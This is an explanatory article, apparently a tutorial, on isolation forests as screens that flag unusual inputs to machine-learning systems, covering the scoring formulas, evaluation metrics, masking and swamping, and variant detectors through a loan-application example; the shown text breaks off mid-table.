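# Isolation forests for flagging unusual inputs to machine-learning systems

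## What an input screen does and what "unusual" means

An isolation forest is an algorithm for finding data points that look unlike the rest of a collection. It builds many random trees, each of which splits a sample of the data at random places until the points are separated, and it gives a high score to a point that is separated after few splits. *Isolation Forest* (Liu, Ting and Zhou, 2008) introduced the method, and a 2012 journal article by the same three researchers described it more fully. Most earlier model-based detectors built a profile of normal data and flagged whatever did not fit it. An isolation forest separates points directly, so it is fast and can work from small samples.

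An isolation forest can serve as an input screen, which scores each request to a machine-learning model before the model acts on it. Such a check is useful because models learn from past data. A lender, for example, might train a model on 200,000 past loan applications and their outcomes, then use it to score new applicants. The model will have learned patterns that held among those 200,000 people. Most models depend on the inputs in daily use coming from the same distribution as the training data. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) calls this the closed-world assumption. Neural networks tend to do well while it holds and worse when it fails, according to *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026).

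An ordinary predictive model produces an answer even when the input makes no sense for its task. Yang and colleagues give the example of a food classifier that receives a selfie. Without a safeguard, the classifier labels the selfie as one of the dishes, possibly with high confidence.

### The route of one request

Suppose a woman applies to the lender for £8,000 over three years. Software turns her application into features, a fixed list of numbers: yearly income 31,000, amount 8,000, term 36 months, 50 months at her address, one application from her device in the past day. From these, the forest calculates an anomaly score between 0 and 1. The score reflects how easily her application separates from the reference data, the past applications on which the lender fitted the forest. Her score is 0.43, below the lender's threshold of 0.60, so her application passes to the loan model.

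The next application is for the same sum, but the address is three weeks old and the device has already sent fourteen applications that day. It scores 0.68. The lender decides what to do next, and the forest has no part in that decision.

The lender can hold the application until a person has looked at it. OpenAI similarly advises developers using AI agents for cybersecurity work to pause ambiguous or high-risk changes for human approval, and to refuse them when no review is available.

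Or the lender can send the application to a safer fallback, perhaps a short set of fixed rules that approves only small loans. In robotics, *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) describes a learned controller inside switching logic, which looks a short time ahead and passes control to a safety controller when it finds an unsafe scenario. Chatbot companies also use fallbacks. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* explains that a narrow set of higher-risk requests is either sent to a less capable model or blocked. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety*, as it stood in May 2026, warned security professionals that automated detection might mistake their work for something risky and reroute it to an older model, GPT-5.2. The chatbot checks look for particular kinds of risky request rather than unfamiliar ones, so they are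 examples of the fallback but not of isolation forests.

The mildest option is to log the score and let the application through. This delays no applicants and gives the lender a record of what the screen would have stopped.

*SHIELD-IDS* (2026) proposes a harsher defence for systems that detect network intrusions. It puts the forest in front of six classifiers and treats any input the forest flags as malicious, without passing it to them. *Identifying Security Platform Product Abuse with Machine Learning* (2026) does the opposite, using a forest to discard events that look ordinary and pass only the anomalies to later stages.

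It is useful to keep each input's score as well as whether it was flagged. Ruff, Kauffmann and colleagues (2020), in *A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection*, point out that a score ranks inputs by how anomalous they are, while a threshold alone gives only a yes or a no. With the scores saved, reviewers can start with the most anomalous inputs, and the lender can change the threshold without refitting the forest.

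### Kinds of unusual input

Ruff and colleagues define an anomaly as "an observation that deviates considerably from some concept of normality". In symbols, if p⁺(x) is the probability density of ordinary data at the point x, the anomalies are the points where p⁺(x) ≤ τ for some small number τ. That covers everything rare, whatever made it rare. Some researchers use narrower words that depend on where the oddity came from:

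- An **anomaly** in the narrow sense comes from a different process than ordinary data do. A script that fills in the loan form with random values produces anomalies.
- An **outlier** comes from the ordinary process and is merely rare, like a surgeon on £400,000 a year who wants to borrow £900.
- A **novelty** comes from a part of ordinary life that is new. The lender starts to offer loans for heat pumps, and applications arrive with amounts and terms that nobody used to ask for.

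The distinction matters because, as Ruff and colleagues note, people often treat outliers as noise to remove, while novelties call for updating the model. They call all three kinds anomalies, though, because the methods for finding them are essentially the same. The lender can't tell from a score of 0.68 which kind it has received.

An **out-of-distribution input** is one that does not come from the distribution of the model's training data. Researchers disagree about how broadly to apply the term. *Self-Supervised Anomaly Detection in Computer Vision and Beyond* (2022) reserves it for samples that belong to none of the training classes, and Yang and colleagues also treat this as the mainstream case. An insurance claim sent to the loan model by mistake would qualify under this narrower definition, since neither "will repay" nor "will default" is a sensible answer to it. An application from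 a region where incomes are twice as high as in the training data would not, because one of those answers still applies. People usually want a model to handle such an application rather than refuse it.

Here, "unusual" means unlike the model's training data, which may differ from the data used to fit the screen. If the lender trained the loan model three years ago and fitted the forest on last month's traffic, the forest could score a heat-pump application as ordinary even though it is unlike anything in the model's training data.

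An **adversarial input** is an input that somebody has deliberately designed to make the model or its screen err, such as an application whose sender has adjusted the declared income and address history until the model approves it. Because the definition depends on intent, an adversarial input may be rare or may look like ordinary inputs.

Anomalies also differ in how many data points it takes to see them. The surgeon's request is a *point anomaly*, odd on its own. A *contextual anomaly* is odd only in its setting. Ruff and colleagues give the example of a mean daily temperature below freezing, which is normal in the Antarctic but bizarre in the Amazon. A *group anomaly* is a set of points that are odd together, such as forty unremarkable applications from one phone in an afternoon. A screen that scores requests one at a time can catch contextual and group anomalies only if the features include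 the context. In the lender's list, the count of applications per device provides that context, and without it each of the forty applications would look ordinary.

### Unusual and harmful are separate questions

An isolation forest measures how far a list of numbers is from other lists of numbers. It has no information about what the sender wants, and a request can be usual or unusual whether or not it does damage.

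| | Harmless | Harmful |
|---|---|---|
| **Usual** | A nurse on an average wage asks for £8,000 over three years | A fraudster applies in a stolen name, with the victim's real income and address |
| **Unusual** | The surgeon on £400,000 asks for £900 | A script sends sixty applications in an hour from one device |

The screen flags the inputs in the bottom row. It handles the nurse and the script correctly, but it wrongly stops the surgeon and lets the identity thief through.

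Examples of harmful inputs that look ordinary are easy to find. *AegisUI* (2026) tests detectors on user interfaces generated by AI agents, some of which carry attacks. One kind of attack changes only one or two button labels, so that a user may click on something they did not intend. An isolation forest with 300 trees mainly caught payloads whose features were far from the usual values, and it missed attacks whose features fell within the range of harmless interfaces. More trees would probably not have helped much, because the forest can't separate an attack from harmless interfaces if the features barely reflect the changed label.

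The surgeon's corner raises a different problem, because false alarms fall disproportionately on people whose circumstances are rare, such as recent immigrants with short credit files. A lender that treats every flagged applicant as suspect will treat these people worse because their circumstances are rare. This is my main doubt about the rule in *SHIELD-IDS* that anything flagged is malicious.

The design relies on the claim that adversarially altered traffic tends to fall in sparsely populated regions of the data. Even where that is true, most of the traffic in those regions may not be adversarial.

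Harm can also mean that the model gets the answer wrong without anyone intending it to. Dario and colleagues, drawing on earlier work by Guerin and others, call unfamiliarity at best a rough proxy for model error, because a model may handle some unfamiliar inputs well and fail on familiar ones. For example, the loan model might score the surgeon correctly and the nurse wrongly.

### Learning what is ordinary without labels

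A classifier trained on examples of harmful requests would target harm more directly than a screen for unusual inputs, but there are often too few examples to train one. Ruff and colleagues explain that anomalies are rare, experts' time for labelling is expensive, and anomalies usually can't be produced deliberately. The examples that do exist seldom represent everything that could go wrong, because anomalies don't form a single class with shared features. Labels also arrive late. *Explainable Adaptive Zero Trust Framework for AWS with Adversarial Robustness Evaluation* (2026) uses an isolation forest to screen activity in cloud accounts, on the grounds that labelled attacks often lag real threats by weeks or months.

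A forest needs no labels, but someone still has to choose the data to fit it on. The lender can use all past applications, including frauds. Ruff and colleagues write such a mixture as (1 − η)P⁺ + ηP⁻, where P⁺ is the distribution of ordinary data, P⁻ is the distribution of anomalies, and η is the contamination, the share of anomalies in the mixture. With 200 undetected frauds among 10,000 applications, η is 0.02. The lender can instead fit the forest only on applications it believes are ordinary, which is called one-class training. *Improving Router Security using BERT* (2026) uses one-class training on router activity. A language model turns short stretches of activity into embeddings, lists of numbers that represent them, and the forest is fitted only on those from harmless activity. Liu and colleagues reported in 2008 that the method works when the training data contain no anomalies.

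The choice changes what the screen can find. Suppose a gang sends 300 nearly identical applications. If they are in the reference data, they form a dense patch there, and number 301 looks like one of a crowd. If they are absent, number 301 lands in empty space. The guide to the Python library scikit-learn, scikit-learn's *Novelty and Outlier Detection*, makes the same point in general terms: anomalies may form a dense cluster when the training data are clean, but not when the data are mixed. (The guide calls the mixed case "outlier detection" and the clean case "novelty detection", a different use of those words from the one above.)

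Ruff and colleagues, however, consider it rare in practice to have a dataset that is confidently known to be entirely normal. The lender can remove the frauds it knows about, but the ones it never discovered stay in the data.

### Three measures of a screen

Measuring how well the screen works does require labels. Suppose the lender's staff review a week of applications by hand and label 1,000 as ordinary and 20 as anomalies. The screen had flagged 30 of the ordinary applications and 14 of the anomalies.

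The **false alarm rate** is the share of ordinary inputs that the screen flags, here 30 out of 1,000, or 3%. The **detection rate**, which many papers call recall, is the share of anomalies that the screen flags, here 14 out of 20, or 70%.

Of the 44 applications that reviewers receive, only 14, about a third, are anomalies. This share is the precision, and it depends heavily on how common anomalies are. With 200 anomalies in the week and the same two rates, 140 of 170 flags would be correct, or 82%. The AWS framework's reported precision on its test data is 94.4%, with 91.2% recall, but its precision would drop in live traffic if attacks were rarer there.

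Both rates change with the threshold. In *Identifying Security Platform Product Abuse with Machine Learning*, flagging 20% of potential alerts captured every malicious event in the historical data, and flagging at most 2.5% captured 40% of them. Picking 2.5% at random would capture only about 2.5%, so the ranking is much better than chance, but a team that could review only 2.5% of the alerts would have missed the other 60% of malicious events.

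The **AUROC** (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures how well the scores rank anomalies above ordinary inputs, without depending on any one threshold. It is the chance that a randomly chosen anomaly scores higher than a randomly chosen ordinary input, so random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. For example, if five ordinary applications score 0.39, 0.40, 0.44, 0.45 and 0.52, and two anomalies score 0.48 and 0.71, there are ten ways to pair an anomaly with an ordinary application. The anomaly at 0.71 scores higher than all five ordinary applications and the one at 0.48 scores higher than four, so the AUROC is 9/10, or 0.9.

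A screen with that result may still disappoint the lender. At a threshold of 0.60, it raises no false alarms but catches only one of the two anomalies. To catch the other, the lender has to lower the threshold below 0.48, which also flags one in five ordinary applicants.

Readers who compare published figures should also check which class counts as "positive". Yang and colleagues describe a convention in which normal inputs are the positives, so a "false positive" is an anomaly that the screen accepts as normal. Under that convention, a false positive rate of 10% at a true positive rate of 95% means that the screen catches 90% of anomalies and wrongly flags 5% of normal inputs.

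## How an isolation forest scores an input

The lender's screen scored one loan application 0.43 and another 0.68. Both scores come from counting the random cuts each application passes in the forest's trees.

The size of the forest depends on two settings, the number of trees (t) and the number of past applications in each tree (the subsample size, ψ, or psi). *Anomaly Detection Isolation Forest*, Hîji's University of Bucharest lecture on the 2008 paper, gives t = 100 and ψ = 256 as the usual values.

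### Growing the trees

The software grows every tree in the same way:

1. Draw ψ applications at random from the reference data.
2. Pick one feature at random, such as months at the current address.
3. Find the lowest and highest values of that feature in the group, and pick a cut point between them, with every point in the range equally likely.
4. Put the applications below the cut point in one group and the rest in another.
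5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 within each group. Stop splitting a group once it contains a single application or several identical ones, or once it lies ⌈log₂ψ⌉ cuts from the start.

The brackets ⌈ ⌉ mean "round up". Since log₂256 is 8, no application in a default tree goes through more than eight cuts. A group that the software stops splitting is called a leaf.

In *Anomaly Detection Based on Isolation Mechanisms*, Cao, Xiang and colleagues (2024) contrast isolation forests with random forests, which are ensembles of trees used for classification. An isolation forest chooses the feature and cut point at random, whereas a random forest chooses those that best separate the labelled classes.

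Random cuts tend to isolate unusual inputs sooner than ordinary ones. Suppose 255 of the 256 applications in a sample come from devices that sent one or two applications that day, and the other comes from a device that sent twelve. The lender uses five features, so the first cut has a one-in-five chance of falling on the device count. If it does, the cut point is chosen at random between 1 and 12, and ten times out of eleven it lies above 2, which isolates the busy device's application in a single cut. An applicant with ordinary values has close neighbours on every feature, and a random cut seldom falls in the narrow gaps between them. In the 2008 paper's illustration, which Hîji reproduces, a point in the middle of a cloud took 12 random cuts to isolate, and a point on the outskirts took 4.

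Implementations differ slightly in how they choose the feature to cut on. The original pseudocode, reproduced in *Hybrid Isolation Forest* (Marteau, Soheily-Khah and Béchet, 2017), can pick a feature that has the same value for everyone in the group, such as a term of 36 months, in which case the cut separates nobody. The version in *Theoretical Investigation on Inductive Bias of Isolation Forest* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by choosing only among features that still have at least two different values.

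The depth limit saves work on points that are very unlikely to be anomalies. Cortes (2021), in *Revisiting randomized choices in isolation forests*, explains that only a point with a shorter path than average can count as an outlier, so there is little gain in separating points that are still together after an average number of cuts. The default limit of eight is somewhat tighter than this argument supports. Eight is the depth of a perfectly balanced tree with 256 leaves, but a fully grown random tree of that size has an average depth of about 10.2.

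### From path length to score

To score a new application, the software runs it down each of the t trees without changing them. At each cut, the software compares one feature of the application with the cut point and sends the application left or right, until it reaches a leaf.

If the leaf holds a single past application, the path length h(x) is just the number of cuts on the way. If the leaf still holds several, the software adds c(size), an estimate of how many more cuts it would take to separate them. An application that passes eight cuts and lands in a leaf with four past applications has a path length of 8 + c(4), or about 10.2. The software then averages the path lengths over all the trees. With E[h(x)] for this average, the anomaly score is

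s(x, ψ) = 2^(−E[h(x)] / c(ψ))

where

c(n) = 2H(n − 1) − 2(n − 1)/n

and H(i) is the harmonic number 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/i.

The formula for c(n) comes from the study of binary search trees, which are used to look up values in a sorted collection. A search for a missing value ends at an empty slot in the search tree, much as an input ends at a leaf in an isolation tree. An isolation tree that separates n points has n − 1 cuts and n leaves, just as a search tree with n − 1 stored values has n empty slots. The formula gives the average length of an unsuccessful search in that search tree, assuming the values were inserted in random order.

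For the default subsample, H(255) is about 6.120, so c(256) = 12.241 − 1.992, or about 10.2. Most descriptions of the method approximate H(i) by ln(i) + 0.5772, which is accurate for i = 255 but poor for the small leaves at the bottom of a tree. For a leaf with two points, the approximation gives c(2) = 0.15, but the true value is 1 because exactly one useful cut always separates two different points. The equivalent form c(n) = 2(1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n) is easier to calculate by hand.

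Dividing by c(ψ) is necessary because paths get longer as trees get bigger. Hîji notes that the average path grows with the logarithm of the number of points, so a path of eight cuts is short for a large tree and long for a small one. After the division, an input with an average path scores 0.5 regardless of tree size. A much shorter path gives a score closer to 1, indicating a likely anomaly, while a longer path gives a score below 0.5, indicating that the input lies in a dense part of the data. If every input in a dataset scores around 0.5, none stands out as an anomaly.

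The score can't reach 0 or 1 in a default forest. Every input passes at least one cut, unless the whole subsample is identical, and a path of one cut gives a score of 2^(−1/10.2), or 0.93. For the lowest score, eight cuts might each remove a single application and leave 248 in the leaf. The path length is then 8 + c(248), about 18.2, and the score is 0.29. So a score "well below 0.5" is more likely to be 0.4 than 0.1.

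With ψ = 256, the woman's score of 0.43 corresponds to an average path of 12.5. That is roughly what she would get if every tree put her application in a bottom leaf with fourteen past applications. The application from the busy device scored 0.68, which corresponds to an average path of 5.7. The lender's threshold of 0.60 corresponds to an average path of 7.6, so the screen flags any application with a shorter average path.

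The formula turns path lengths into scores without changing how the inputs rank, so a lender that only wanted to rank applications could skip it and sort them by average path length, shortest first.

### The exact expected depth for one feature

For years nobody had an exact expression for the average that a forest approximates. Zheng and colleagues derived one for data with a single feature. They assumed that each tree contains all n points and that there is no depth limit, so every point ends up alone. With the points in order from x₁ to xₙ, their Theorem 3.5 gives the expected depth of the point xᵢ as the sum of two parts:

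- for each gap to the left of xᵢ (j = 2, …, i), the fraction (xⱼ − xⱼ₋₁) / (xᵢ − xⱼ₋₁)
- for each gap to the right of xᵢ (j = i + 1, …, n), the fraction (xⱼ − xⱼ₋₁) / (xⱼ − xᵢ)

In both parts, the numerator is the width of a gap between neighbouring points, and the denominator is the distance from xᵢ to the far end of that gap. In *RIFT*, Szalai and Horváth (2026) interpret each fraction as the gap's apparent size from xᵢ, so a wide gap nearby looks large and a narrow gap far away looks tiny. A point in a dense cluster has many nearby gaps, whose fractions add up to a long path. For a distant anomaly, the gaps within the cluster have tiny fractions, and only the wide gap between the anomaly and the cluster adds much to the path length.

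Zheng and colleagues prove the theorem by treating the two ends of the group around xᵢ as a random walk that closes in on xᵢ with each cut. A quicker way to see why it holds is by considering one gap to the left of xᵢ and the stretch from the gap's far end to xᵢ. A cut outside the stretch leaves all of it in one group, so the first cut inside the stretch determines whether the gap adds to the path of xᵢ. If that cut lands in the gap, it adds one cut to the path. If it lands nearer to xᵢ, it separates the gap from xᵢ, and the gap can never add a cut. Since all cut points are equally likely, the chance that the cut lands in the gap is the gap's width divided by the length of the stretch. The same argument works on the right, and adding up these chances for every gap gives the expected number of cuts.

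For the five values 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10, the table shows how much each gap contributes to each point's expected depth. The scores use c(5) = 2(1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + 1/5) = 2.57.

| Point | Gap 1–2 | Gap 2–3 | Gap 3–4 | Gap 4–10 | Expected depth | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/1 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 6/9 | 2.50 | 0.51 |
| 2 | 1/1 | 1/1 | 1/2 | 6/8 | 3.25 | 0.42 |
| 3 | 1/2 | 1/1 | 1/1 | 6/7 | 3.36 | 0.40 |
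| 4 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/1 | 6/6 | 2.83 | 0.47 |
| 10 | 1/9 | 1/8 | 1/7 | 6/6 | 1.38 | 0.69 |

For the point 10, the sum is 0.11 + 0.13 + 0.14 + 1 = 1.38. The wide gap contributes a full cut, because some cut has to separate 10 from 4, and the three narrow gaps add only 0.38. The score for 10 is 2^(−1.38/2.57) = 0.69. For the point 3, the sum is 0.50 + 1 + 1 + 0.86 = 3.36. This point has a neighbour on each side, so isolating it takes at least two cuts. Its score is 2^(−3.36/2.57) = 0.40.

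A score of 0.69 is close to the maximum here, since no point in a five-point tree can score above 0.76. In a default forest, the same score corresponds to an average path of 5.5 cuts, although the shortest possible path is one cut. Scores from forests with different values of ψ are therefore not directly comparable.

The theorem also helps to explain what an average path means. If the five values were 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, the expected depths would be 2.08, 2.83, 3, 2.83 and 2.08, and their average, 2.57, would equal c(5). The same is true of any number of evenly spaced points. Cortes describes the forest's reference depth as the expected depth in uniformly random data. A score above 0.5 therefore means that an input is easier to isolate than a typical point in data with no structure. Even when the points are evenly spaced, the end points have shorter paths than the middle one, and this bias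 toward the edges affects which anomalies the forest misses.

### Inputs that are not in the trees

A screen mostly scores new inputs, which are not in any of the trees. Zheng and colleagues show in an appendix that the expected depth of a new value between two reference points lies on a straight line between the depths of those two points. In the example, a new value of 7 is halfway between 4 and 10, so its expected depth is halfway between 2.83 and 1.38, or 2.11, and its score is 0.57.

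The expected depth stops changing beyond the ends of the data. A new value of 1,000 has the same expected depth as the point 10 and scores 0.69. A new value of −50 scores only 0.51, because it always ends up in the same group as the point 1. The software picks every cut point between the lowest and highest values in a group, so no cut falls outside the range of the reference data, and the score does not measure how far a value lies beyond that range. An absurdly high income therefore has the same effect on an application's score as one just above the highest income in the tree.

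### Several features and a limited number of trees

The lender uses five features, and no comparable formula is known for more than one. Calculating a point's expected depth separately on each feature and taking the average does not always give the right answer. Zheng and colleagues show this with the four points (1, 1), (2, 3), (3, 4) and (4, 5). For (1, 1), the average is 492/288, about 0.2% above the true value of 491/288. They suspect that no general formula exists, because each cut can change which features still have different values in a group, and the number of possible situations grows exponentially with the number of features.

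A real forest also has a limited number of trees, so its average differs somewhat from the expected depth. Zheng and colleagues prove that the probability of an error of ε cuts or more is at most 2·exp(−2ε²t/n²), where t is the number of trees and n is the number of points in each fully grown tree. This guarantees that the average approaches the expected depth as trees are added, but it's of little use at ordinary settings. For 100 trees with 256 points each and an error of one cut, the bound is 1.99, which is uninformative because a probability can't exceed 1. Lowering the bound to 5% would take about 121,000 trees.

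Their experiments are more encouraging. They drew 100 points each from a normal, a uniform and an exponential distribution, and took single features from a dataset of iris flowers and two datasets of network traffic. They grew between 100 and 1,000 trees, repeated each setup ten times, and compared the average depths with the theorem's predictions. The error fell quickly as they added trees. The number of trees for a particular screen is chosen during fitting.

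The theorem also leaves out the depth limit. Zheng and colleagues justify this by saying that a limit doesn't change the relative order of the points. That is not strictly true, because c(size) gives every point in a leaf the same estimate, even when some would have needed more cuts than others. But this mostly affects points deep inside the data, whose order rarely matters for screening.

### Why each tree gets a small sample

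Each tree receives only 256 of the 200,000 past applications. Small samples help an isolation forest because they reduce two errors called masking and swamping.

Masking occurs when anomalies hide one another because they lie close together. In the five-point example, adding a sixth value, 11, raises the expected depth of 10 by one full cut, to 2.38, because a cut must now separate 10 from 11. The score of 10 falls from 0.69 to 0.57. A neighbour at 10.01 would have the same effect, because the extra fraction is the width of the gap divided by itself, which is always 1.

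The gang with 300 nearly identical applications is a larger case. If the lender grew a single tree on all 200,000 applications, some early cuts might separate the gang's applications from the rest. Isolating each one would then take about 10.6 more cuts on average, enough to make them look ordinary.

The gang's applications make up 0.15% of the reference data, so about 68% of the subsamples of 256 contain none of them, 26% contain one, and only 6% contain two or more. When a subsample contains one, there are no others from the gang near it, so a few cuts can isolate it, and the gang's next application can land in the same leaf. When a subsample contains none, the next application lands with whichever ordinary applications border the region where the gang's applications fall. If the gang's values are unusual, those neighbours tend to have short paths too.

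Swamping is the reverse error, in which the screen flags ordinary inputs because they lie close to anomalies. The value of 7 in the example scored 0.57 partly because the presence of the 10 lowered its expected depth. Similarly, an honest applicant whose details resemble the gang's might get a short path in any tree that contains a gang member. Most of the trees contain none, so this has little effect on the applicant's average path length.

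Liu and colleagues emphasised in 2008 that isolation allows far smaller samples than earlier methods could use. The forest only has to separate the few points that are easy to isolate, and a small sample of the other points is enough for that. Szalai and Horváth's detector measures gaps directly instead of making random cuts, but they also build its large-scale version from random samples, typically of 256 points. They also cite masking and swamping as reasons.

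Subsampling helps only with small clusters of anomalies, because it reduces the number of anomalies in a tree but not their share. If the gang's applications made up 5% of the reference data, each subsample would contain about thirteen of them, and separating them from each other would take more than four extra cuts on average. A smaller ψ would help somewhat, and so would removing known frauds from the reference data before fitting.

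### Computational cost

To grow a tree, the software compares each of the ψ applications with at most one cut point per level. A tree has at most ⌈log₂ψ⌉ levels, so it takes about ψ log ψ comparisons, and the forest takes t times as many. Training time is therefore O(tψ log ψ), where O(…) means "grows no faster than in proportion to". With the default settings, training takes 100 × 256 × 8, or roughly 205,000, comparisons, plus a similar amount of work to find the lowest and highest values in each group, which a laptop can do in a moment.

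That expression doesn't include the size of the reference data, so fitting takes the same time for 20,000 past applications as for 20 million, apart from the time spent drawing the samples.

To score one application, the software makes at most eight comparisons in each tree, or 800 in all. The scoring time per input is O(t log ψ), and it doesn't depend on the number of features because each comparison reads only one. Speed matters for a screen because the applicant is waiting while it runs.

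An isolation forest also uses little memory. Cao and colleagues note that a fully grown tree with n leaves has 2n − 1 nodes, so a default tree has 511 and the forest has at most 51,100. Each node needs to store little more than a feature, a cut point and links to the next two nodes.

Methods that depend on distances between points can require much more computation. Comparing every pair among 200,000 applications would take about 20 billion distance calculations. The exact version of Szalai and Horváth's detector has this problem, and they call it impractical for datasets much larger than 10,000 points.

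### Early comparisons with other detectors

Speed was a large part of the original case for the method. In 2008 Liu and colleagues compared the isolation forest with ORCA, a distance-based detector that runs in close to linear time; the local outlier factor (LOF), which compares the density of data around a point with the density around its neighbours; and random forests. They reported that the isolation forest did well against all three in AUROC and processing time, especially on large datasets. By 2012 they had also compared it with the one-class support vector machine (SVM), which learns a boundary around most of the data, and reported that the forest outperformed it too.

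In these comparisons, a method's inventors tested it against the competitors of their day, so the results are mainly of historical interest. Later evidence is more mixed. Cortes (2021) considered the isolation forest perhaps one of the best all-round detectors across combined benchmarks, but found that it typically leads only on certain types of dataset. In his test of the standard algorithm on three public datasets, the AUROC was 0.957 on Pendigits, 0.827 on Annthyroid and 0.718 on Satellite. The low score on Satellite is weaker evidence against the method than it seems, because the anomalies in that dataset cluster around several minor groups, and Cortes says forests tend to beat other methods on this type of data.

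The isolation forest is still a standard baseline. In October 2026, Szalai and Horváth tested their detector against it on synthetic data and ADBench, a public benchmark collection, and reported comparable accuracy. The clearest gain was that scores from their sampled version varied much less from one random run to the next.

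## Anomalies the forest misses, and the alternatives

An isolation forest misses an anomaly when separating it takes about as many random cuts as separating an ordinary input. This tends to happen in five situations, and researchers have designed variants for each. Most variants help with the fault they target, but several do worse than the plain forest on other data.

### Gaps between clusters

One cut can isolate an input at the edge of the data, but an input with ordinary data on both sides needs at least two, however far away its neighbours are.

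An isolation forest can miss an anomaly that lies between two groups of ordinary values. Suppose a lender's customers borrow either small sums for emergencies or large sums for cars, and the ordinary amounts, in thousands of pounds, are 1, 2, 3, 4, 10, 11, 12 and 13. An application for 7 is £3,000 from its nearest neighbours, while every ordinary amount has a neighbour £1,000 away. If each tree contains all nine values, the depth formula for one feature gives 7 an expected path of 3.23 cuts and a score of 0.54. The ordinary amounts 1 and 13 have expected paths of 2.94 cuts and score 0.57, so the forest ranks both as more anomalous than 7. If the ordinary amounts were instead 1 to 8, an application for 11 would also be £3,000 from its nearest neighbour, but it would be at the edge of the data and would score 0.67, the highest of the nine.

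Zheng and colleagues worked out how wide the gap around an anomaly must be before a forest ranks it first. They did the same for a k-nearest-neighbour (k-NN) detector, which scores a point by its average distance to the k closest reference points. Their conditions use these quantities:

- U and L are the widest and narrowest gaps between neighbouring ordinary values.
- κ = U/L and δ = U − L both measure how unevenly the ordinary values are spaced.
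- n₀ is the number of ordinary points, n₁ the number of anomalies, and n the total.

| Anomaly | Gap the forest needs | Gap k-NN needs |
|---|---|---|
| One, at the edge | more than Uκ | more than U + (k − 1)δ/2 |
| One, in the centre | of order √(n₀κ) | of order kδ |
| A cluster of n₁, at the edge | of order n₁²κ | of order kδ |

"Of order" means that constant factors are left out. The forest is guaranteed to find a single anomaly at the edge if the gap is wider than Uκ. If the gap is narrower, some arrangements of the ordinary data will keep the forest from finding it. For an anomaly in the centre, the gap the forest needs doubles when the number of ordinary points quadruples and κ stays the same.

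The k-NN conditions all depend on k, which the user must choose, usually without labelled anomalies to test it on. For the cluster, k must also be much larger than n₁ and much smaller than n₀. The forest's conditions depend only on the data. Zheng and colleagues conclude that the forest flags anomalies less readily than k-NN, especially central ones, but adapts better without tuning.

The proofs cover only one feature and assume that κ is at least √(n + 3). This assumption is mild, and it held for 930,738 of the 930,751 features without repeated values in OpenML, a public collection of datasets. But for 256 points it makes κ at least 16, so the guarantee for an anomaly at the edge applies only when its gap from the other points is at least sixteen times the widest ordinary gap. This is a worst-case limit, and in experiments with 20 random points, the forest detected edge anomalies that were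 not especially far from the rest.

An isolation forest can miss anomalies that are surrounded by ordinary data. Marteau and colleagues scattered 1,000 ordinary points with two features between circles of radius 1.5 and 4, and fitted 512 trees on 64 points each. The AUROC was 0.925 for anomalies around the outer edge and 0.441 for anomalies in the hole, slightly worse than guessing.

Their Hybrid Isolation Forest adds a second measurement, the distance from an input to the centre of the reference points in its leaf. An input in the hole may pass through many cuts, but the points that share its leaf are some distance away. Combining the two measurements raised the AUROC over all the anomalies from 0.793 to 0.937. However, they chose the weight of each measurement by maximising that same AUROC, which requires labels that a lender may not have. On real network traffic, adding the distance produced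 small gains that were not always statistically significant. A one-class SVM, also tuned with labels, did as well as the hybrid on the ring.

Another fix, proposed by Cortes (2021) in *Isolation forests*, keeps the trees but scores an input by the density of data around it. At each cut, the software divides the share of the group's points on the input's side by the share of the group's range on that side. It then multiplies these ratios along the path. A product well below 1 indicates a sparse region.

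In the example with nine amounts, a single cut at 1.5 isolates the ordinary value 1. That value is one ninth of the points in one twenty-fourth of the range, and dividing the first share by the second gives a density ratio of 2.7. Cuts at 5.5 and then 8.5 isolate the anomaly at 7, with ratios of 0.89 and 0.80 and a product of 0.71. Path length ranks 1 as more anomalous because it was isolated in fewer cuts. Scoring by density correctly ranks 7 as more anomalous, since its ratio is lower.

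Cortes compared the two kinds of score on 17 public datasets, using identical trees. The average AUROC was 0.791 for path length and between 0.784 and 0.798 for the versions of the density score built from these ratios. The differences on individual datasets were much larger. One density score raised the AUROC on the Satellite dataset from 0.705 to 0.852 and lowered it on ForestCover from 0.868 to 0.570. A lender without labels could not tell whether switching to density scores would improve its detection or worsen it.

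### Anomalies that cluster

Masking can make an anomaly look almost ordinary. In the earlier example with the values 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10, adding a second anomaly at 9.9 lowers the score for the value 10 to 0.57, while the ordinary value 1 scores 0.55. This small difference leaves little room for a threshold between them.

Even so, the forest handles clusters better than some neighbour-based detectors. Szalai and Horváth made a synthetic dataset in which the anomalies form one tight cluster. The forest's AUROC was 0.956, against 0.365 for the local outlier factor (LOF) and 0.002 for k-NN, which ranked almost every anomaly below almost every ordinary point. The nearest neighbours of a clustered anomaly are other anomalies, so its distances to them are unusually small. If a gang's 300 applications are in the reference data, k-NN needs a k well above 300 to compare them with points outside the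 group.

Smaller subsamples can break up a cluster of anomalies, but they can also worsen detection on other datasets. Szalai and Horváth tested this on their detector, RIFT, which also averages over many small samples. On a mammography dataset with many nearly identical anomalies, cutting the sample from 256 points to 4 raised the AUROC from 0.859 to 0.914. On the Satellite dataset, the same change lowered it from 0.677 to 0.611.

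SCiForest, which the inventors of the isolation forest proposed in 2010, places its cuts deliberately. Cortes describes how it works. At each step, the software forms several random weighted sums of two features. For each sum, it looks for the cut that leaves the values on each side as similar as possible, as measured by

gain = (σ_all − (σ_left + σ_right)/2) / σ_all

where σ is the standard deviation of the values in the whole group or on one side of the cut. It then uses the sum and cut with the highest gain. Because both sides count equally however few points they hold, this rule tends to split off one or a few extreme points at a time.

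Cortes's alternative, the Fair-Cut Forest, weights each side of a cut by its number of points. Among the values 1, 2, 3, 4, 9.9 and 10, its first cut always falls between 4 and 9.9, where a random cut would fall 66% of the time. It then halves each remaining group, which isolates the anomalies, 9.9 and 10, after two cuts and the ordinary values after three, so the anomalies stand out again.

He compared the detectors on nine datasets, which include these five:

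| Dataset | Anomalies | Plain forest | SCiForest | Fair-Cut Forest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite | around several minor groups | 0.716 | 0.608 | 0.825 |
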